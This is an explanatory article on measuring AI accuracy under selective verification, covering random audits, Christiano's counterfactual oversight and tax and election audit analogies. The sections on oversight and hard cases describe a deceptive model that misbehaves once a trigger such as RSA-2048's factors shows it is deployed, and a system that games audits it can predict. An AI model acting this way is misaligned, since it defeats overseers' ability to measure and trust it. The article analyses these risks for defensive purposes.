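# Random audits and delayed ground truth: measuring an AI system's accuracy when only some outputs are easy to check

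## How checking only the checkable distorts a track record

People judge an AI system largely by its track record, the set of past outputs that someone has confirmed as right or wrong. Some outputs are easy to check, such as code that comes with tests. Others take an expert weeks to check, or depend on an event that has not happened yet. If the record includes only the outputs that are easy to check, it measures accuracy on those alone, and the system's accuracy across all its outputs may be quite different. Medical statisticians encountered this problem more than forty years ago, and several fields have since developed ways to measure accuracy despite it.

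### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument. A proof without a Lean version has to wait for a mathematician to check it, and the wait can be long. OpenAI had already written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten earlier research-level problems, that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes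 a senior colleague who tried to read the October manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

The share of results with a Lean version depends on what one counts. The repository's own figure is about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The two figures may well describe nearly the same proofs. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "result families", and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can hold a principal result together with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. If each family has one main result, 42% of them is about 156, close to the 162 manuscripts.

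Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory, and found that Lean had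 verified only one. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4%) were withdrawn, and seventeen (2.4%) were either withdrawn or revised. Neither figure measures the error rate, because both count only the errors that somebody happened to find within about two days, when outside mathematicians had hardly begun to read hundreds of the manuscripts.

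The Lean-checked results can also make the release look better than it is, for a different reason. A false theorem has no valid Lean proof, so an attempt to formalise it fails and its manuscript stays out of the formalised group. Every result in that group is therefore correct, at least as stated in Lean. Because this would be true even if every other manuscript in the release were wrong, the group's perfect score gives almost no information about the rest.

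### What the record is a record of

An accuracy claim needs a defined population, which is the full list of outputs the claim covers. For its October release of 722 manuscripts, OpenAI put roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A claim about how often the model succeeds on open problems must cover all 4,000, including those on which it made no progress. When OpenAI announced ten earlier proofs in August at a cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. The October release did include statistics on attempted problems, though Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems themselves.

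The claim also needs a ground truth, the answer that a scorer treats as correct. Even for a proof, this isn't quite trivial. In September, OpenAI had published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, with a Lean version attached. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code reflects a genuine solution. So the machine check settles whether the formal proof holds, but a person still needs to read the written proof to find out whether it holds.

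Verification selection occurs when outputs enter the track record because people could check them, and these outputs differ in accuracy from the rest. If easy-to-check and hard-to-check outputs are right equally often, checking only the easy ones doesn't distort the measured accuracy.

### A thousand outputs

A hypothetical system has produced 1,000 outputs. Of these, 700 are quick to check, and 95% of them are right. The other 300 are slow to check, and 70% of them are right.

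| | Outputs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to check | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| Slow to check | 300 | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 125 | 87.5% |

The system's owner checks the 700 quick outputs correctly and reports an accuracy of 95%, but the system's true accuracy across all outputs is 87.5%. A user who trusts the record expects one error in twenty and gets one in eight. The record includes only 35 of the system's 125 errors, because the other 90 are in outputs that nobody checked.

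The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. For each output let C be 1 if someone checked it and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Write E for the average over the whole population. Then E[C] is the share checked, E[R] is the true accuracy, and E[CR] is the share of outputs that are both checked and right. Accuracy among the checked outputs is E[CR] / E[C]. The covariance of C and R, which measures how far being checked and being right go together, is by definition

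Cov(C, R) = E[CR] − E[C] × E[R].

Dividing both sides by E[C] gives

Cov(C, R) / E[C] = E[CR] / E[C] − E[R].

The right-hand side is the accuracy among checked outputs minus the true accuracy. The bias of a track record is therefore the covariance between being checked and being right, divided by the share checked. In the example, E[CR] is 0.665 and E[C] × E[R] is 0.7 × 0.875 = 0.6125, so the covariance is 0.0525. Dividing by 0.7 gives 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points, which is the gap between the true accuracy of 87.5% and the 95% accuracy among checked outputs.

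Equivalently, the bias equals the share of outputs left unchecked times the difference in accuracy between checked and unchecked outputs, here 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points. The owner knows the unchecked share and the accuracy of the checked outputs, but not the accuracy of the unchecked ones.

If checking has nothing to do with correctness, the covariance is zero and the bias disappears. Suppose the owner checks 60% of each kind, with no eye to which outputs look right: 420 quick outputs, of which 399 are right, and 180 slow ones, of which 126 are right. That makes 525 right out of 600, or 87.5%. (These counts assume that the checked outputs mirror their kind exactly. A real selection by chance would scatter around 87.5%.)

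The bias can also change sign. Many organisations check an output only after somebody complains about it. Suppose users flag 200 of the 1,000 outputs and 80 of those turn out to be wrong. The recorded accuracy is then 120 out of 200, or 60%. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.875 = −0.055, and dividing by 0.2 gives a bias of −27.5 points, so the system looks far worse than it is, though it made the same 125 errors. A record that mixes routine quick checks with complaints could err in either direction, and readers can't tell which from the record alone.

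### Two earlier versions of the problem

Begg and Greenes analysed the medical version in a 1983 *Biometrics* paper on diagnostic tests. To check a test result, doctors need a definitive procedure such as a biopsy or an angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels). These procedures are expensive and carry risks, so doctors tend to order them after a positive result and hesitate after a negative one. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias.

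Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick. The test flags 80 of the sick patients, a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones, a specificity of 90%. Doctors order the definitive procedure for all 170 patients with a positive result but only one in ten of the 830 with a negative result. Those 83 negatives include 2 of the 20 sick patients the test missed and 81 healthy patients. Among patients with a definitive answer, the test caught 80 of 82 sick people, an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and cleared 81 of 171 healthy people, an apparent specificity of 47%. Its overall accuracy among these patients is 64%, compared with 89% among all patients. Checking positive results more often than negative ones has made the test's sensitivity look higher than it is, and its specificity and accuracy look lower.

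In machine learning, this problem is called selective labels, a term from 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The standard example is bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a statistical tool that predicts whether the defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such tools. The court can find out whether a prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant. Suppose the judge notices things in court that are missing from the tool's data, and jails people partly on that basis. If the judge reads those signs well, the released defendants are safer than the jailed ones who look identical on paper. A tool scored on released defendants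 will then seem better at recognising safe people than it would if the court released everyone the tool rated as safe. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe the same structure in lending, where repayment is visible only for people who got the loan.

The bail case is harder to check than the medical one because no procedure can establish what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas a biopsy would show whether a patient who tested negative has the disease.

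Selection can also damage a model that learns from the checked cases. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The training labels came only from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart. The models ranked those patients fairly well by risk, but they ranked untested patients worse than chance. Doctors mostly send a patient with a harmless-looking electrocardiogram for catheterization when something else has alarmed them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a harmless-looking electrocardiogram can therefore be associated with disease, and a model can learn that association even though it doesn't hold for other patients. Some of the drop may also come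 from a change in the outcome measured, because the researchers had to use serious cardiac events within 30 days for untested patients.

### Why more quick checks do not help

In the running example, lengthening the track record by checking more quick outputs does not reduce the bias. Suppose the owner has checked 100 of the 700 quick outputs and found 95 right. The share checked is 0.1, the covariance is 0.095 − 0.0875 = 0.0075, and the bias is 0.0075 / 0.1, or 7.5 points. The bias is the same with all 700 checked, because the covariance and the share checked grow in proportion.

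Checking more quick outputs makes the record look more precise. If the quick outputs come from a long stream of similar ones, the usual 95% margin of error around the record is about 4.3 points after 100 checks, 1.6 points after 700 and 0.5 points after 7,000. The interval narrows around 95%, while the true accuracy of 87.5% lies outside it even at 100 checks, so the owner grows more confident in a wrong figure. More careful checking doesn't solve this either. Having a second expert check every quick output would catch marking mistakes but still leave the 300 slow outputs uncounted.

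To learn about the outputs that are slow to check, we have to check some of them or assume that they resemble the quick ones. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, but we can't test it on a record that contains only quick checks. Sutherland clearly does not want to make it for the manuscripts without a Lean version.

To remedy this, the evaluator has to choose which outputs count on some basis other than ease of checking. In a random audit, the auditor draws outputs at random from the whole population, and experts check every one drawn, however difficult that is. With importance weighting, the auditor can sample some kinds of output more heavily than others. The auditor fixes each output's chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, in advance and weights each audited output in proportion to one divided by that probability. In a third design, a machine judge, which is a model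 that marks outputs with little effort but some errors, marks the whole population, and a small random audit measures how far off its marks are. When the answer does not exist yet, the evaluator can record a system's predictions before anyone knows the result, keep all of them, and score each one when the ground truth arrives.

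## Random audits and what they guarantee

The arithmetic behind a random audit is simple, but it holds only if the auditor follows every step of the procedure.

### The procedure

The auditor first lists the population, with one entry for every output that the accuracy claim covers. An output missing from the list can't be selected, so the audit provides no evidence about it. The auditor also has to choose what counts as one entry. OpenAI's October release, for example, could be listed as 722 manuscripts or 372 result families. The two lists can give different accuracies, because a family with five manuscripts counts five times on the first and once on the second.

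Next the auditor freezes the outputs, so that nobody can improve the ones drawn for expert checking and leave the rest alone. That would make the audited outputs more accurate than the others. OpenAI revised fourteen of its manuscripts soon after publishing them, and an auditor of that release would have to say which version of each manuscript the experts scored. One safeguard is to publish a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. Colorado audits its election results against paper ballots. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024), counties must hash and upload their list of ballots and the machine's record of the votes even when they are only practising the audit.

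The auditor draws the sample only after that, in a way that nobody could have predicted. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 434-261-116* sets a timetable for this. Counties that run one common type of audit submit their verified ballot list and unofficial results by 5 p.m. on the sixth day after the election. On the seventh day, officials hold a public meeting to set the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the selection. Colorado holds its meeting on the thirteenth day, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025). The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes how officials there roll twenty ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed.

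If the auditor picks outputs by judgement instead, the audit is again subject to verification selection. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, reports that reviewers who have a tool's stated confidence start with the least confident outputs. This is sensible for catching errors, but it measures accuracy poorly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) warns that a review weighted towards low-confidence outputs can underrepresent the errors among confident ones. Importance weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection, but the simplest design gives every output the same chance.

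Experts then check every output drawn. If they drop the ones that take too long, the audit becomes another record of what was quick to check. Some checks will still fail because an expert runs out of time or can't reach a verdict, and those outputs have to stay in the count. The FRC, the UK's regulator for auditors, holds accountants to a strict version of this rule. They must perform the check on every selected item, and if neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative is possible, they must treat the item as an error.

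Finally, the auditor reports how many outputs were right, wrong and unresolved, with a margin of error. Nine right out of ten and 900 right out of 1,000 are both 90%, but the margin is much wider for the first. The auditor should also set the sample size beforehand, because an ordinary 95% interval is designed to be computed once, not recomputed after every check until the result looks decisive. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) and recomputed the interval after every task, up to 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which is an interval built for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, though by the end it was wider on average.

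### Why a random draw works

In the running example, 875 of 1,000 outputs are right, and the auditor draws 100 at random, so each output has a 1 in 10 chance of selection. With R as before (1 for a right output, 0 for a wrong one), the expected number of right outputs in the sample is the sum of 0.1 × R over all 1,000 outputs, which is 0.1 × 875 = 87.5. Dividing by 100 gives an expected sample accuracy of 87.5%, the same as the true accuracy. The calculation doesn't depend on how long outputs take to check, so the auditor doesn't need to know which ones are slow or that slow ones are wrong more often.

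The bias formula for track records gives the same result. A random draw gives each output the same chance of being checked, whether it is right or wrong, so the covariance between being checked and being right averages zero over all possible draws.

R could stand for any other property of an output, such as being longer than a page, being about number theory, or containing a kind of mistake nobody has described yet. The same sum shows that each property is, on average, equally common among the audited and unaudited outputs. An auditor who picks a "representative" sample by hand can balance only the properties they think of.

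A single draw can still be lopsided. Out of 100 audited outputs we expect 30 slow ones, but anything from about 22 to 38 would be unremarkable. The standard error measures how far luck of this kind typically moves the estimate:

√(0.875 × 0.125 / 100) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

(The standard error falls to 3.1 points if we account for the auditor drawing a tenth of a finite list without repeats.) The usual 95% margin is about twice the uncorrected standard error, here 6.5 points, so a typical audit gives a range of roughly 81% to 94%. This range just excludes the 95% that the owner reported from 700 quick checks.

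The narrow range depends on how the auditor drew the outputs as well as on the marks. If 88 of the 100 audited outputs are right, we know for certain only that at least 88 of the 1,000 are right and at least 12 are wrong, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 8.8% to 98.8%. Choi and colleagues call such limits identification bounds and keep them separate from the guarantee that the sampling design provides. An auditor who had picked the same 100 outputs by hand and given them the same marks could claim only the wide range, unless readers accepted further assumptions.

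The 6.5-point margin relies on an approximation that works well when the sample contains a fair number of both right and wrong outputs. Hoeffding's inequality, which Choi and colleagues apply to audits, gives a guarantee that holds for any accuracy. The chance that an audit of n outputs misses the true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). With 100 outputs and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 13.6 points, about twice as wide because the guarantee assumes nothing about the true accuracy.

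Choi and colleagues also tested audits on data where they already knew every answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 80.54% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers hid the marks, grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence, drew answers at random from each group in proportion to its size, and repeated the exercise 5,000 times. With 200 marks per audit, the bias was close to zero and the typical error was 2.46 points. The formula above gives about 2.8 points for 200 answers drawn without grouping. This is good evidence for the sampling theory, but little evidence about expert audits of hard outputs, because marking a multiple-choice answer takes no skill.

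The guarantee requires every output on the list to have a known chance of selection above zero, a condition called positivity. The draw must not depend on whether an output is right, and every drawn output must be marked correctly. Ameur and colleagues list similar conditions, and they recommend random human audits as the default over panels of machine judges because the validity of an audit "follows from a design the evaluator controls". An auditor can publish the random seed and the list of outputs, whereas a panel relies on the assumption that its judges make independent errors, which may be false.

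The guarantee also covers only the outputs on the list. Extending it to next month's outputs requires assuming that the system stays the same and that next month's tasks resemble this month's. The margin of error may also need to be wider, because tasks often come in related groups. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared some system better than another in 18.8% of the simulations. Treating each repository as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

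### Christiano's counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed random checks as a way to supervise AI systems that make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to follow. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines a system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Each time the system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it consults anyone, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted, so the actual feedback can arrive long after the decision.

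One person can oversee many machines this way, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. A system that makes a million decisions a day and consults its overseer on 0.001% of them would do so about ten times daily. Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the rate to zero: an overseer who is hardly ever consulted may forget the job, and the system needs some real feedback to learn what the overseer would say.

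In a second post, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes the idea as a change to ordinary machine learning. Developers normally collect examples, label them with the right answers, train a model and deploy it. The examples can go out of date, and the model may have learned coincidental patterns that don't hold for the cases it handles after deployment. Under counterfactual oversight, developers keep labelling after deployment. They randomly select some of the cases the system has already decided, label them, and use them for further training. Any case the system decides might later be selected.

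The argument depends on this order of events. When the system makes its decision, no case has a label yet, and the random draw has not picked which cases will get one. As long as the system can't predict the draw, the cases that later receive labels can't have any "noticeable difference" from the cases that don't. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases must then behave well on the unlabelled ones too. The general argument for random selection is that it balances every property on average, including properties nobody has thought of. Christiano applies this argument to the properties a system might use to tell whether a case will be labelled.

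"Behaves well" here has to mean on average and within sampling error, since a sample can easily miss a rare failure. In a later post on *low stakes alignment*, Christiano discusses when an average is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so developers have time to collect new data and retrain the system before bad behaviour adds up to serious harm. This rules out, for example, a system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. A random audit can still measure such a system's average accuracy, but we can't tell from the average whether the system is safe to use.

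Christiano expects counterfactual oversight to be overkill in most cases. Developers can often use a method that takes fewer resources, and he would be surprised if they ever really needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose training examples. He wanted to know whether supervised learning would fail for very capable systems. If an almost perfectly robust method exists and takes fairly few resources, people will probably find some method that works, whether or not it's this one.

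His remark is about training, and I would not extend all of it to measurement. Hand-picked examples may well be enough to train a good model. But in the running example, a track record built from convenient checks was off by 7.5 points without anyone trying to cheat. Measuring accuracy therefore needs a random sample even in ordinary cases, while a secure random number generator matters only if someone, or the system itself, could exploit a predictable one.

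Random selection also doesn't make the labels correct. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of a grant for this work, Christiano says it is an open challenge to help people oversee systems in domains too complex for them to reason about unaided.

### Are random checks just validation?

Machine learning developers already test their models on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. If the validation examples and the cases in deployment are independent draws from the same source (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), accuracy on the validation set predicts accuracy in deployment. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether random checks during deployment add anything to validation.

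Their exchange began with another proposal by Christiano, "Learning the prior", which Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. Christiano wanted a model to make predictions about unfamiliar data the way a person would after absorbing an enormous dataset. Developers would first use machine learning to find a text of background assumptions that fits the dataset and that people find plausible. They would then train a model to predict the forecasts a person would make using that text. Shah liked that each model would handle only the kind of data it was trained on.

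Hubinger replied in a post of his own that training data and deployment data can never be fully alike, because only deployment data comes from real use. A deceptive model might act on exactly this difference. In Christiano's example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Seeing them would tell the model that it is no longer in training. Hubinger thought the real merit of Christiano's proposal was what he called verifiability, meaning that a person with the background text can work out what any of the model's answers should have been. Developers who check randomly chosen answers therefore get a representative sample of how the model behaves in actual use. Hubinger added that a deceptive model has much less freedom if it knows that people will check its answers at random than if it knows that they will simply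 trust the data to be i.i.d.

In the comments, Shah asked how this differed from using a validation set. When developers check a random part of the deployment data, they split it into a checked part and an unchecked part. The random split makes the two parts identically distributed, so by the standard theorem the result on the checked part applies to the unchecked part. Shah therefore saw verifiability as a new name for something machine learning already had a good name for, and he opposed adding jargon. It also has the same weak points, since it fails if the model can predict which answers people will check. His example was a model that forecasts COVID cases with a sensible formula unless someone has factored RSA-2048, in which case it forecasts a billion cases. He did not see how verifiability would help with that.

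By the end they agreed on most of it. Shah suggested that similarity between training and validation data matters for a model's capabilities, while similarity between validation and deployment data matters for safety, and Hubinger accepted this. They still disagreed about whether people could accept a model's answer because the model justified it convincingly, without working out the right answer independently. Hubinger wanted to allow this, but Shah pointed out that it assumes whatever convinces a person is true. Hubinger shared the worry, but noted that other proposals for supervising AI, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, already depend on a similar assumption.

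I think Shah is right about the statistics. A random audit of deployed outputs is a validation set, and it needs no new theorem. Hubinger's argument is a good objection to the common practice of collecting the validation set before deployment and assuming that later cases will be similar. A random audit doesn't need that assumption for the outputs it samples from, whatever data the developers used for training. Random checks would find nothing wrong with the COVID model until somebody factored the number. They would then catch the absurd forecasts as fast as the sampling rate allowed, possibly after people had acted on some of them.

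### Hard cases

**Discarded outputs.** Suppose the system in the running example produced 1,200 outputs, and the owner threw away 200 weak ones, 40 of which were right, before anyone made the list. The system then got 915 of 1,200 right, or 76.3%. An audit of the 1,000 listed outputs will still give about 87.5%, and a larger sample won't change that. That figure is correct for the outputs that users receive, but it overstates how often the system succeeds.

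*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) describes how election auditors can handle an incomplete list of ballots. The auditor needs only an upper limit on the number of ballots cast, and adds phantom entries to make up the difference if the list falls short. If the auditor draws an entry with no ballot behind it, the auditor treats it as an "evil zombie", a ballot marked in whatever way most damages the reported result. This keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result below the stated limit, and it adds no work if the list was complete. *MERGE* (2024), a design for in-person voting at remote locations, uses the same rule for ballots that are late or lost in the mail.

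For the 1,200 outputs, the method adds 200 phantoms and counts each phantom drawn as wrong. The estimate then averages 875 / 1,200, or 72.9%, which errs on the cautious side because it is a little below the true 76.3%. The upper limit has to come from a source other than the owner's list, such as the system's request log.

A random audit can overstate accuracy if auditors replace slow outputs with quick ones. Of 100 audited outputs, about 30 will be slow to check. An auditor under time pressure might give up on 10 of these and quietly check 10 quick ones instead. The hardest outputs are probably the least accurate. If only 4 of the abandoned 10 are right, the other 20 slow outputs contain 17 right ones, because slow outputs are right 70% of the time overall. On average, the auditor then finds 66.5 right among the original quick outputs, 17 among the remaining slow ones and 9.5 among the replacements.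 The measured accuracy is 93%, but the true accuracy is 87.5%. Even if the abandoned outputs were no worse than other slow ones, the swap would raise the result to 90%.

If the auditor had kept the 10 unfinished outputs in the count, the reported accuracy would range from 83.5% if all of them are wrong to 93.5% if all are right. That range is wide, but it contains the true accuracy, and it should be wider still to allow for sampling error. The accountants' rule of counting every unfinished item as an error gives the lower figure.

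At a technical clinic, ISCA (2013), the professional body for accountants in Singapore, considered whether an auditor may replace a selected item. It cited the rule that an auditor uses a replacement when the procedure is "not applicable" to that item. For an AI system, a duplicated line in a log might qualify, since there is no separate output to check, but a proof that its referee could not judge does not. Substitution is hard to detect afterwards because the final report still shows 100 outputs and 100 marks. If the list and the seed are published before the checking starts, anybody can work out which 100 outputs should have a mark and notice a substitution. Whatever the rule on replacement, some outputs will remain unresolved however long the experts try.

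**Auditors who know how confident the system is.** An expert who spends days checking a difficult output may be inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt if the system was 99% sure. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 87.5%, and experts pass all the right outputs but also two out of every five wrong ones. The audit will then report 87.5% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 92.5% on average. A bigger sample only narrows the margin of error around 92.5%, and that margin doesn't account for the experts' mistakes. Financial auditors call this non-sampling risk, which IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) defines as the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling.

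The system's confidence is a bad guide to its accuracy. When Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions that involve images, all eight were overconfident on average, and the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 points. Their method uses confidence only to group the outputs before a random draw, and it works even when the confidence figures are far off. But seeing those figures while marking could bias the expert.

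So the expert should not see the system's confidence, or any machine judge's verdict, until the mark is final. Two experts can also mark each output separately and then resolve their disagreements. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) appears to do both in its audits of 650 LinkedIn records that the language model Qwen had labelled. Its ground truth is a "blind reconciled reading", which presumably means that the readers could not see the model's labels and settled their differences afterwards. Blinding is harder for a long proof or report, because the text itself may sound confident.

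If a system can predict which 100 outputs the auditor will pick, it can put extra effort into those. If it gets 99 of them right and stays at 87.5% on the other 900, the audit will show 99% accuracy when the true figure is about 89%. The system could predict the picks without breaking any encryption if the auditor checks every tenth output, sets the seed before the outputs exist, or requests additional logs only for the cases due for audit.

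Random audits work well even against a system that tries to evade them, as long as it can't predict which outputs will be checked. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) considers a stream of AI decisions, each with a confidence score. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability γ. To keep the share of errors that escape review close to a target, the threshold rises when a spot check finds an error and falls slightly when a routine review finds one. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ) / n, where η sets the size of the threshold's steps and n is the expected number of errors. With η and γ both at 0.05 and 1,000 expected errors, the gap is at most 4 percentage points.

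The proof holds however the decisions arise, even if they come from an adversary who adapts to every earlier audit. It requires the expert to recognise every error under review, and each spot check to be independent of the decision. A system that could predict the spot checks could limit its confident errors to decisions that nobody would review.

For a finished batch of outputs, the election procedure of finalizing the files and then rolling dice in public is enough. If outputs go into use one at a time, the auditor has to make a fresh draw after each one, because anyone who learned a single seed set at the start could compute every later selection.

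## How far selected records have differed from random ones

A random audit takes more work than recording whichever checks are convenient, so its value depends on how misleading the convenient record would have been. Measuring this requires a selected record and a random or complete one from the same population. Tax authorities have kept both for decades, and medical researchers have reconstructed the comparison from hospital data. The differences are often large, and estimates from the selected record can be too high or too low.

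### Tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for its National Research Program, sampling some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others, and examines each return almost line by line. Its operational audits are meant to collect unpaid tax. For many of these, a formula scores every return by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and experienced auditors choose among the high-scoring returns. They then examine only the items that look doubtful.

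Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, compared the two approaches using the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had audited every return in this set, so the researchers knew the result of each audit. They treated the set as the population and simulated different ways of choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

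When they chose at random, 53.1% of audits recovered less than $200, which they counted as no change. When they chose the returns for which a model predicted the largest recoveries, the no-change rate fell to 36.5%. Somebody who saw only the model's choices would conclude that 63.5% of returns understate the tax by $200 or more, while the random choice puts it at 46.9%. The model's choices also recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million from the same number of random audits, so the average recovery per audit was about 3.4 times as high. (These rates describe the research program's mix of returns, which differs from the mix among all US taxpayers.)

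Operational audits also have a low no-change rate. *IRS’ Return Selection Process* (1999), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers 1.07 million face-to-face audits of returns that the IRS received from 1992 to 1994. When the IRS had selected the return by score, 26% of audits ended with no change. We can't subtract this from the 53.1%, because the years differ, operational audits are narrower, and GAO did not use a $200 threshold.

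The no-change rate also depends on what counts as a change. According to a later GAO report, in audits of refundable tax credits the IRS counts a case as a change if the taxpayer never replied or sent too little information. Counting unresolved items as errors is cautious in an accuracy claim, but here it makes the IRS look better, because the IRS treats a low no-change rate as a sign that it is auditing the right people.

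Some taxes have no random audits, so the comparison depends on a model. *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* (Erard, 2002) studied the 59,176 estate-tax returns filed in 1992. The IRS audited about 17% of them and assessed an average of $54,739 in extra tax. Erard estimated the average over all returns at $25,600, less than half as much. This is weaker evidence than the simulation on random audits, because nobody could check the estimates for the unaudited returns.

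Erard also explains why adjusting for what is in the database may not be enough. Suppose the IRS flags every return that claims more than $1,000 in charitable donations. An official finds receipts attached to half of the flagged returns and sends only the other half for audit. Those audits find that taxpayers overstated their donations by 25% on average. An analyst who can't see the receipts will assume the same overstatement in the unaudited half, although all of those claims were legitimate. Erard's model tries to allow for such hidden reasons for selection by estimating each return's chance of audit together with its likely error.

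Selected returns don't look worse on every measure. Among small businesses in Chicago with receipts between $25,000 and $100,000, Erard's model predicted an average of $3,750 in unreported revenue on audited returns and $4,056 on unaudited ones. Audited returns still had the larger total understatement of income, $13,551 compared with $10,567, because those businesses overstated expenses by more. The IRS was selecting for the total change in tax, so whether it selected a return was a weak indicator of unreported revenue alone.

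The random record also has flaws. For tax year 2001, the IRS drew 46,007 returns and sent about 93% of them for audit. It accepted some of the others after small corrections, and for 186 it reused the results of an earlier audit. It estimated that year's underreported tax at $80.3 billion and overreported tax at $4.9 billion. Auditors also miss some errors on the returns they examine, and the IRS adjusts its estimates for this. Operational audits probably miss more because they cover fewer items, so comparing the raw results can understate how much worse the selected returns are.

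### Audits that recover money and measure the population

Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, calls even fully compliant taxpayers in the research program "guinea pigs". Henderson and colleagues therefore asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate the average error across all returns.

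The simplest approach is to audit the returns with the highest predicted recoveries, update the model with the results, and average its predictions over the whole population. A variant picks a tenth of the audited returns at random. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts most returns into groups by predicted recovery. It samples the groups with higher predicted recoveries more often, picking returns at random within each group. Returns with low predicted recoveries still have a known chance of selection, so importance weighting can correct for the uneven sampling.

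The researchers repeated each simulation 20 times. In the table, bias is the average error of the population estimate as a percentage of the true figure, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across repetitions.

| Choice of returns | Tax recovered | No-change rate | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
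| Highest predictions and a random tenth | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest recovery | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
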